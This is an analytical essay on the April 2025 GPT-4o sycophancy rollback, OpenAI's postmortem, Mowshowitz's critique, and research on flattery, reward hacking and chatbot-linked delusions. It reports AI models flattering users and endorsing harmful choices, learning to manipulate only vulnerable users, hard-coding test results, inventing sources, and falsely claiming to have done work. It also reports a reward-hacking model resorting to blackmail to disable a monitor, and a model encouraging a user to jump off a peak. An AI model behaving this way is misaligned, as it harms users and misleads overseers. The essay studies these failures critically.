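# Zvi Mowshowitz on the GPT-4o sycophancy episode of April 2025

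## What happened in April 2025, and how did the update pass OpenAI's checks?

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so heavily, and endorsed such bad ideas, that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long weekly roundups on AI in his newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covered the episode as it unfolded. In his roundup *AI 114 Liars Sycophants and Cheaters* (2025), he counted GPT-4o's flattery among the dangers that people had long predicted from AI, now arriving early and in a form still fairly harmless and easy to spot. He then went through OpenAI's explanation almost point by point in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025).

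The fault is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or of their interests. It has a lot to do with post-training, which comes after a model has learned from text and shapes how it behaves as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, and OpenAI scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Each source of scores is called a reward signal. OpenAI weights and combines several signals that measure such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

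Another of those signals is that the April update broke a rule already written in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the relevant passage, which includes the instruction "don't be sycophantic" and calls for a firm sounding board rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and gave it little publicity, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". That detail comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times reconstruction for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

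Users began posting examples at once. One had asked ChatGPT about a joke business plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduced the answer, which included the line "It's not just smart — it's genius". The user said ChatGPT also recommended putting $30,000 into the venture. Another user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. According to Georgetown Law, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Users chose which answers to share, so these examples show what the model could produce but not how often it did. OpenAI gave no rate in either of its public accounts.

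On Sunday 27 April, Altman admitted in a post, which Willison preserved, that ["the last couple of GPT-4o updates"] had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. Someone outside the company extracted the text from before and after the change, and Willison compared the two versions. OpenAI had replaced the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking" with "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

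OpenAI later confirmed that the old system prompt's line about vibes was not to blame, though it had seemed responsible for a few days. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had written of a system message with "unintended behavior effects", and Willison chose to believe the line was the cause. Other observers said the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was only a stopgap while OpenAI replaced the model itself. The replacement began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours.

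OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which had made answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised more user testing before release, broader evaluations and a choice of default personalities. Willison found the statement "relatively thin" and Mowshowitz found it "paper thin". OpenAI published the full postmortem, which described the checks before launch, on 2 May.

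The version that OpenAI restored was still somewhat sycophantic. eWeek traced the problem to an update of 27 March, and *When an AI tells you you're perfect*, from Vox's Future Perfect newsletter, also reports that people found the late March version excessively flattering before the April update arrived. At Futurism, Al-Sibai wrote that Altman's admission came after weeks of complaints. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to that March version, which staff called GG, because an older one would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Altman's phrase "the last couple of" updates had also covered GG. OpenAI told the public that the restored model was more balanced, and it presumably was, compared with the April update.

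### What the checks showed

The first check OpenAI lists is offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions that it runs on a model before release. They cover maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI uses the scores to estimate how useful people will find the model. The April update did well on them, including the ones about behaviour, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that engineers had built many candidate versions and kept only the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety.

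The next check is hands-on testing by experienced staff, which OpenAI informally calls a vibe check. The testers know the Model Spec well, and the company wants their taste as much as their knowledge of the rules. Some of them reported that the model felt "slightly off". According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about a change in tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

The reporters heard a stronger account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found the candidate off, too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true, since OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and a Slack channel is not a formal finding.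 But if the three employees are right, the testers had correctly identified the problem before launch, and "slightly off" understates their warning.

OpenAI's safety evaluations dealt with problems other than sycophancy. Those that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested how its models answer in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. Its tests for hallucination and deception served more to track progress than to block launches. It checked for help with cyberattacks or bioweapons only in potentially frontier models, and specialists tested only those models and risky new products by attacking them. The postmortem contains no separate safety result for the April update. But checks aimed at malicious users could miss sycophancy, because a user who brings a rash plan to a chatbot and gets praised for it isn't malicious.

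The last check on the list is the A/B test, in which some users get the new version and OpenAI compares their reactions with those of other users. The comparison covers thumbs data (thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers), side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the update's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. This result deserved less weight than it got, because OpenAI had also added thumbs data to the update's reward signals, so the test relied partly on a measure that training had already pushed up.

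The reporters put the vibe check after the A/B test, while OpenAI lists the A/B test last. The order made little difference to the outcome, because in both accounts OpenAI knew about the testers' doubts and the users' approval when it made the decision.

### Why the numbers won

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update that had done well in evaluations and an A/B test only because its testers had subjective concerns. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought that decision was the biggest miss of the episode.

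Nathan Lambert (2025) gives the most sympathetic explanation in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He estimates that a release like this one involves hundreds of signals, and nearly all of them were positive. Models that feel odd are common in development, and testers struggle to say what is odd about them. They can talk themselves into thinking that the model is fine or that it isn't. Researchers also build their careers on raising benchmark scores, so they naturally trust measurements over a gut feeling.

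Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. Lambert rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. He says the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies do not think about retention at all. He may well be right about the trainers, but a rise in daily returns could have counted in the update's favour on launch day even if nobody wanted flattery.

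A sycophancy evaluation would have given the testers their own number to cite, and OpenAI would not have had to invent one. Its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public collections of test questions. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company definitely should have had one. He also raised the harder question of what the tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. Lambert gives one reason for doubt, which is that ChatGPT's memory feature makes the model behave differently for different people. A thorough evaluation would therefore need invented users spanning the whole range of normal use, which nobody can cover completely. Not having the test was clearly a lapse, but it is much less clear whether one bad score among hundreds of good ones would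 have stopped the launch.

### Mowshowitz on the testing

Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for the postmortem and called it far better than nothing, but he was scathing about what it revealed. He quotes the commentator John Pressman, who had complained that outsiders still could not tell whether this was a deployment blunder or a five-alarm fire. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had disclosed little about how the training went wrong. But he thought there was enough evidence to judge the decision to launch, and he considered the process "close to a five alarm fire". In his view, OpenAI had not tested for one of the most likely failures, even though such a test is not hard to make, and had then ignored the experts who noticed the problem anyway.

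Mowshowitz's most modest demand is that OpenAI test for everything in the Model Spec that a model might plausibly get wrong. The document already exists, so the list of things to test is limited. These tests would have covered sycophancy, which the Spec addresses, without anyone having to foresee the problem.

Mowshowitz did not think this was enough. He argues that OpenAI tests for particular things and not for worrying things in general, so a new sycophancy test would address the last failure but not the next one. He wanted, at a minimum, a massive brainstorming session about what else might soon go wrong, followed by tests for each problem identified. OpenAI had conceded that its evaluations would not catch everything, and proposed to rely on real-world use to find the subtler problems. Mowshowitz agreed that evaluations would miss things and added that this would become far more true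 with time. Learning from release works when a fault is visible and OpenAI can still reverse it, and he does not expect even his own proposed tests to be adequate for superintelligent systems.

Mowshowitz would give the testers a veto. He appeals to Chesterton's fence, the maxim that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why it is there. In his view, if experienced testers say that something is off, the company must at least find out what, and it must not launch if it cannot. Once it knows, it can try to persuade them. In April the testers had a feeling that something was off, but they would have needed an argument to stop the release. A veto would have required the people who wanted the release to make the argument instead.

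In response, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve model behaviour at each launch, and to let problems of personality, reliability, deception or hallucination block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. Mowshowitz read this as at least a form of the veto he wanted, and was stunned that it had not already been the rule. He was less enthusiastic about a planned "alpha" phase with volunteer users, since giving a model to volunteers is for many purposes already a release.

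OpenAI promised to weigh the testers' judgement, as it had in April, but did not promise them a veto. It did not say how serious an objection must be to stop a release, or who makes the final decision. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the April update and what scores a model needs for release. It also noted that OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged independent verification of them.

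One could object that these precautions are excessive for a fault that lasted, by Lambert's count, about three and a half days. Lambert doesn't say so, and he wants OpenAI to take every change to the model very seriously, but several of his remarks support the objection. He calls the episode a simple error of training and evaluation, finds it impressive in some ways that such things don't happen more often, and wonders whether the update might have been the better assistant for most purposes. Also, if many sound models feel odd in development, testers with a veto will sometimes hold up a good one.

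But the update went out to about 500 million people a week, by OpenAI's own figure. *The dangers of sycophancy*, published in the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, calls releasing this kind of update to so many people an "extremely irresponsible rollout". The quick fix is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the fault was so blatant that users were posting it as a joke. Users had complained for weeks about the milder flattery of the March version, and OpenAI restored that version.

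The veto also wouldn't have delayed OpenAI much. The company counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, so stopping to explain a tester's unease would have meant a handful of delays in a year. The objection is stronger against the search for failures that nobody has named yet, because that search has no natural end and Mowshowitz gives no rule for deciding when a company has tested enough.

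## Why did training on user approval produce flattery, and what did Mowshowitz conclude?

In its postmortem of 2 May, OpenAI gave what it called an early assessment of why the April update had made the model so flattering. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI described only one in any detail, an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what the primary signal measures or how much influence it lost.

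Training on user approval can produce flattery even if nobody rewards it on purpose. As an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.2 and the main signal has the remaining 0.8, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. The flattering answer wins once approval's weight passes about 0.43. Now suppose two teams each propose a change that would raise approval's weight from 0.2 by 0.15. With either change alone, the honest answer still wins by about 0.70 to 0.64, but with both, the weight reaches 0.5 and the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. OpenAI described roughly this pattern, in which changes that pass their tests separately fail when combined. Mowshowitz drew the general caution that a new signal can upset the balance that was keeping an old problem under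 control, so problems fixed earlier in training can return.

OpenAI was more tentative about memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Mowshowitz predicted that memory would make flattery more effective, if only because the model would know what each user finds flattering. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves* reports a different link between memory and sycophancy. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, recalled that people bristled at the profiles a chatbot's memory had built of them, with entries such as "has narcissistic tendencies". By his account, developers hid the profiles and trained the model to flatter, and turning memory off does not undo that training. The claim rests on his recollection,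 and OpenAI did not mention it.

Mowshowitz also took the postmortem to mean that OpenAI had used thumbs data in training for the first time. Willison read it in much the same way and was surprised, since the company had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on thumbs data, which implies only that this particular signal was new. In its 29 April statement, OpenAI had presented thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of the signals it normally uses to teach models to apply the Model Spec. The two statements could both be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently in training, for instance to help select example answers for the model to imitate.

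If thumbs data was new to training, it is the obvious cause of the flattery, but if OpenAI had already been using it, how much influence it had matters more than whether it was used. Users had also complained about the March version, before OpenAI released a model trained with the new signal, so that signal can't be the only cause.

### Why approval favours flattery

A thumbs rating comes from the person who asked the question. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Lambert quotes, thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, especially when that person is the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make a similar conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They did not test it, but they worked out exactly when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief.

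They assume an idealised form of training, which multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes. Let p be the chance that the model agreed with the false belief beforehand. Training changes that chance by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Under weak pressure, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average reward, but under strong pressure a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh a good average for corrections. The factor p(1 − p) makes the change small when the model almost never agrees with false beliefs, because training then has very few agreeing answers to amplify.

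Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models, which are programs trained to predict what people prefer, score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer or disputes the model's first one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more candidates increased flattery on those prompts and reduced it on the others. So optimising for human preferences does not always produce flattery, and on most of these prompts it favoured correction. But these questions had known answers, and raters have a much harder time checking advice on whether someone should leave their husband. Also, none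 of the reward models was OpenAI's.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster, yet the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models were also given 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, and endorsed the action 47% of the time.

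The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with either a flattering or a critical model. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. In another experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

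These ratings are similar to thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, since both are immediate judgments by the person with a stake in the answer. However, Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval. They had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approving. The experiments therefore show that people prefer hearing they were right to hearing they were wrong, but not that they would prefer flattery to a tactful and balanced answer.

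Mowshowitz's own objection goes beyond flattery. He expects approval ratings to mislead wherever the best result for the median user differs a lot from the best average result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an answer leaves 95 users better off by 1 point each and 5 users worse off by 50 each. If everyone rates it accordingly, 95% approve and the median user gains, but the average effect is a loss of 1.55 points. A thumbs-down counts the same however much harm the answer did, and a deluded user may well click thumbs-up.

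The problem may be worse than this arithmetic suggests, because a model can learn to treat the 5 differently. Five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as drug use and rewarded it for encouraging those urges. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable like this, the model learned to identify them and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard sycophancy tests often showed no increase after training.

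The simulation made this easier than it would be in real life. The vulnerable users' background details implied that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist, and another language model supplied the ratings. Still, Williams and colleagues did not need most users to reward bad advice to get this result, and comparing average ratings would not have revealed the problem.

### Whether to reward it

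Mowshowitz concluded that a company may use binary feedback to assess a model but must not use it as a reward, and that it should be very careful with other kinds of user feedback. He found no such commitment in the postmortem. OpenAI had said on 29 April that it would change how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That plan keeps users' approval in training and tries to measure it better. Mowshowitz noted that ChatGPT still occasionally asked him whether he liked its personality.

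Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, wanted a stricter rule that would bar any reward based on users' responses. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Shear argues that both steps of post-training can go wrong. A model that only imitates good answers may end up going through the motions, while one trained by reinforcement learning can find a shortcut to the reward. Shear accepts that risk when the reward comes from maths problems, where the shortcut produces technically correct answers that don't hold up. But when the reward comes from user metrics, the shortcut is to manipulate people, and he warns that the model "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS". Mowshowitz said he would put it differently but mostly did not disagree.

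Lambert is less categorical. He infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings, which he finds unusual but workable. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, one of which a rater preferred, whereas thumbs data rates one answer at a time. The problem was probably that the new reward model was too easy to over-optimise, meaning that training kept raising the predicted score after it had stopped tracking anything useful. He adds that reinforcement learning, given several rewards, will always optimise the simplest one. "Always" is surely too strong, but the remark points to a weakness in the worked example above. If flattery is easier to learn than accuracy, approval can dominate training even at a modest weight.

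The ratings still have real advantages. They cost the company nothing, and they come from people doing things that no test anticipated. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Lambert agrees that people click it in frustration, but he has long wondered who clicks thumbs-up. Using only the complaints could still encourage flattery, because people also complain when they hear that their plan is bad. Lambert adds that a better personality improves everyday work such as coding, and that it is extremely hard to separate this benefit from the traps of engagement. He criticizes OpenAI for training on user data without sufficient controls and for making its training more complex faster than it improved its tests. That is fair, but controls only help if someone notices when training starts to favor flattery, and in April OpenAI noticed after release. Mowshowitz's rule depends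 less on the people in charge noticing such problems.

Mowshowitz's distinction between assessing a model and rewarding it is less clear than it sounds. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that A/B tests of chatbots mainly track whether users come back. A company that keeps whichever version does best is therefore selecting for retention, whatever signals it used in training. Mowshowitz would probably agree, since he names A/B testing alongside thumbs data as a cause of sycophancy. Choosing among a few finished versions applies much less pressure than scoring every answer during training, so his rule would remove most of the problem. But the rule alone would not have stopped the April launch, which was based partly on an A/B test.

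Anthropic has since described a method close to what Mowshowitz asked for. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which someone wanted advice on what to do in their own life. A Claude model graded these conversations and judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not.

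These figures, which look far better than the 51% in the Science study, measure something different. Cheng and colleagues picked cases where a crowd had already judged the user wrong, while Anthropic counted all requests for guidance, including the many where agreeing with the user is reasonable. Anthropic also graded its own product with its own model, though its staff checked a small subset by hand.

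To reduce the problem, Anthropic wrote artificial relationship dilemmas that imitated the ways users push back. Claude produced two answers to each, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, its written account of how Claude should behave. To test the result, the researchers took conversations that real users had shared through the thumbs buttons, in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and gave the new models the start of each to see whether they would change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it improved on other topics too. Anthropic could not say how much of this came from the new training, because so much else changes between generations. The result still suggests that a company can use thumbs data without making it the reward.

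### From a rewarded habit to a general drive

Mowshowitz feared that if training rewards sycophancy enough, a model may go from a habit of it to a generalised drive to behave that way, which could be extremely difficult to root out. He saw a parallel in two other models of early 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 was notorious for hard-coding answers so that its programs passed their tests, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 made up sources and claimed to have done things it had not. He thought both had learned to cheat in general because training rewarded them for cheating. Such cheating is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward signal without doing what its designers wanted it to measure.

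Mowshowitz expected the problem to grow. More capable models find more loopholes and are given more tasks, including more complicated ones, so the chance that some task rewards cheating approaches certainty. He also thought that a company that discovers a hack it had missed would have to go back to a version of the model from before it learned the hack, however expensive that might be. The evidence for all this was thin at the time, because the accounts of what had gone wrong in training came from commentators reasoning backwards from the models' behaviour.

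Later experiments partly support him. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to repeat a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran or hard-coding the expected results. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in scenarios unrelated to coding. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. The model did not behave worse in runs where it never learned to cheat.

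That is a wider spread than Mowshowitz described, but it turned out to be avoidable. When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, it still cheated, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. The reward was the same, so the damage depended on what cheating meant in context. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such prompts in another replication, so the finding is not settled.

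OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much sillier case, in which its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, starting with GPT-5.1. The habit came from a reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, though, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI suspects that later training helped it spread by reusing answers that already mentioned the creatures. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it still talked about goblins.

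So a habit can spread beyond the setting where a company rewarded it, and it can outlast the reward. None of this work shows flattery growing into a broader drive, and the simulated therapist of Williams and colleagues is evidence against it, since it learned to flatter only the people who would reward it. Claude's improvement on topics beyond relationships may mean that better habits spread too. Mowshowitz's claim looks well supported for cheating but only plausible for sycophancy.

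### The argument about a model's character

In the online debate, the commentator John Pressman, who had complained about how little OpenAI disclosed, argued that developers keep being surprised by their models because they do not understand the "Logos", a Greek term used in philosophy and theology to mean roughly the rational order of things. His definition is hard to follow, but the practical idea is that the training material and rewards fit together and already imply what kind of character the model will have. A developer who rewards whatever makes people click thumbs-up should therefore ask what sort of personality would earn the most clicks, and expect a flatterer.

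To predict the next word of a text, a language model has to infer who wrote it and why from every clue, including the style. On this view, it will also draw conclusions from its training about what kind of thing it is. Pressman complained that people on LessWrong, the forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, think only about the endpoint, when a system has escaped every constraint, and ignore how it develops before then.

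Mowshowitz accepted much of this. He admitted that people who think as he does often refuse to consider such evidence, and he said that getting the character right would help a lot. But he was less willing to explain everything this way. When Pressman explained o3's invented sources in these terms, Mowshowitz saw no need to bring in personalities. He thought o3 kept claiming to have checked the documentation because training had probably rewarded such claims.

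Mowshowitz mainly disagreed about how much a developer can rely on a model's good character. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher known for long experiments with language models, had said that one could safely scale Claude Opus up to superintelligence. Mowshowitz thought Pressman was making a similar mistake, though he acknowledged that Pressman would word the view very differently. Mowshowitz expected that good character would not be enough once systems became far more capable, because the constraints that now limit their behaviour would stop working. He also rejected the idea of removing external constraints so that a better character can develop. Even if a very capable system has a pleasant personality, someone still has to work out what it will end up doing under the pressures it faces.

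The reward-hacking experiments partly support both sides. A sentence telling the model that cheating was acceptable changed what it became, much as Pressman would expect. But Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Its stated beliefs were a poor guide to how further training would change it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge a model's character by talking to it.

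## Do chatbots cause delusions, and how could anyone tell?

ChatGPT's flattery looked most dangerous when the user was already losing touch with reality, as with the person it praised for coming off medication. Six days after OpenAI began withdrawing the April update, Rolling Stone described people who had apparently fallen into spiritual delusions while talking to ChatGPT. The press soon called this "AI psychosis".

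Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, which are false beliefs that a person holds despite evidence against them. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) credits the term "AI psychosis" to Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus University in Denmark, who asked in a 2023 editorial whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis" instead, because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause psychosis.

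People use the label for three different claims. The most alarming is that chatbots start delusions in healthy people. A more modest claim is that they worsen an illness that someone already has or is developing. The third is that they only supply the content of delusions, in which case taking them away would prevent no illness. A person who would once have had delusions about scripture now has them about ChatGPT.

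The press accounts of 2025 rarely make clear which claim a case supports. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a round-up of these reports, describes a 26-year-old software developer in Toronto who spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward, convinced he was living in a simulation. A 42-year-old accountant in New York came to believe the same thing. He asked ChatGPT whether he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed it completely, and it assured him he would not fall. His delusion lifted after he asked ChatGPT follow-up questions. Another man, who had bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, decided OpenAI's executives had killed an AI entity called Juliet, and died after attacking police with a knife. The chatbot's replies in such cases can be appalling, but a news report cannot show what would have happened to the same person without those replies.

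Mowshowitz read the Rolling Stone article while he was writing about OpenAI's postmortem. He thought the pattern was not new but that the April update had made it much worse, and he said he would love to know how often it happened. The pattern did predate the update, since a mother complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 about her son's "delusional breakdown". The evidence that the update made things worse was weaker. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher, said that when the update came out he began getting at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" by email as usual. He called this purely anecdotal, and most people with such theories are not psychotic.

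### How many cases would chance produce?

Sceptics answer the press accounts with a base rate. Journalists love a story about technology driving people mad, and a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many whose first psychotic episode happens to follow their first long conversations with it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to a statement by Altman that Raicu cites in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. If 25 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, a round figure for the general population, then

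800,000,000 × 25 / 100,000 = 200,000

users would fall ill in a year even if chatbots had no effect. If only one in a hundred of them had been talking to ChatGPT at length beforehand, there would still be 2,000 striking stories a year.

The same arithmetic is also consistent with a serious effect. If chatbots raised the rate by a tenth, another 20,000 people would fall ill each year, and nobody could tell from a single story whether its subject was one of them. So the base rate is a good reason not to infer a cause from anecdotes, but it isn't evidence that chatbots are harmless. It also does little to rebut the claim that they worsen existing illness, because that claim is about people who were already unwell.

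Heavy users may also be at higher risk to begin with. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 and screened them for early symptoms of psychosis. Those at elevated risk were no more likely than the others to have tried a chatbot, but among people who had, 22% of the elevated-risk group used one several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. Everyone answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. If the symptoms came first, illness would be more common among heavy users even if chatbots had no effect.

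In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to estimate how common AI psychosis is by asking 4,156 readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of it. He assumed that each reader knew about 150 people well enough to notice, or 623,400 people in total, so the 77 cases they reported came to about 1 in 8,000. To check the method, he also asked how many of these people were called Michael or had an identical twin, and got close to the known rates.

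Readers described 60 of the cases clearly enough for him to classify them as some form of AI psychosis. Of these people, 19 already had a psychotic illness, and another 19 had a major risk factor such as drug use. Another 16 had become cranks but were not psychotic. Only 6 had no known risk factor and seemed fully psychotic, so he estimated the rate under this strict definition at about 1 in 100,000 people a year.

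Even those 6 cases may be coincidences. At the rate of 25 per 100,000, about 156 of the 623,400 people would have developed a psychotic disorder that year anyway, and some of them would have been using chatbots. Alexander's survey is compatible with chatbots causing no psychosis. If chatbots did cause all 6 cases, they would have added about 4% to the usual number of new cases, an increase few hospitals would notice.

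### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI could look at the conversations themselves. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some users are in both groups.

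OpenAI had worked with clinicians on detailed guides to the signs of distress, and looked for those signs in ChatGPT's traffic. It called the results an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially. When a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 2 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis, and the detector flags both of them along with 5 healthy users. The measured rate would be 0.07% instead of 0.02%, and 5 of the 7 users flagged would be healthy. OpenAI said it had to tolerate some false positives but did not say how many.

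Mowshowitz thought the figures were far too low. In *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, he wrote that 0.07% was at least ten times lower than the incidence of psychosis and mania in the general population. He concluded that either OpenAI's detection was poor or most people with these conditions don't show signs of them in their messages. But incidence counts only new cases, and 25 per 100,000 a year is 0.025%, which is lower than 0.07%. His comparison works better with the total number of people who have such a condition, though many of them are well in any given week.

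He made a similar argument about suicide, since about 5% of people are suicidal at some point in a year. If each were suicidal for only one week, the weekly figure would be about 0.1%, lower than OpenAI's. But Mowshowitz says suicidal periods often last much longer, and OpenAI counted only explicit signs of planning or intent. He is probably right that OpenAI misses many people, but it is hard to estimate how many. The estimates also count people who show signs of illness while using ChatGPT, whether or not it contributed to their illness.

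### Testing the chatbots

It is easier to test whether a chatbot will go along with a delusion. Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis* used Grok-4 to play users who grew steadily more psychotic over 12 messages, and then to grade the replies of 11 models. DeepSeek-v3 did worst by far. When one user proposed to leap off a peak to see whether he could fly, it encouraged him. GPT-4o went along with users somewhat more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did. GPT-5 was a notable improvement because it sounded supportive while pushing back.

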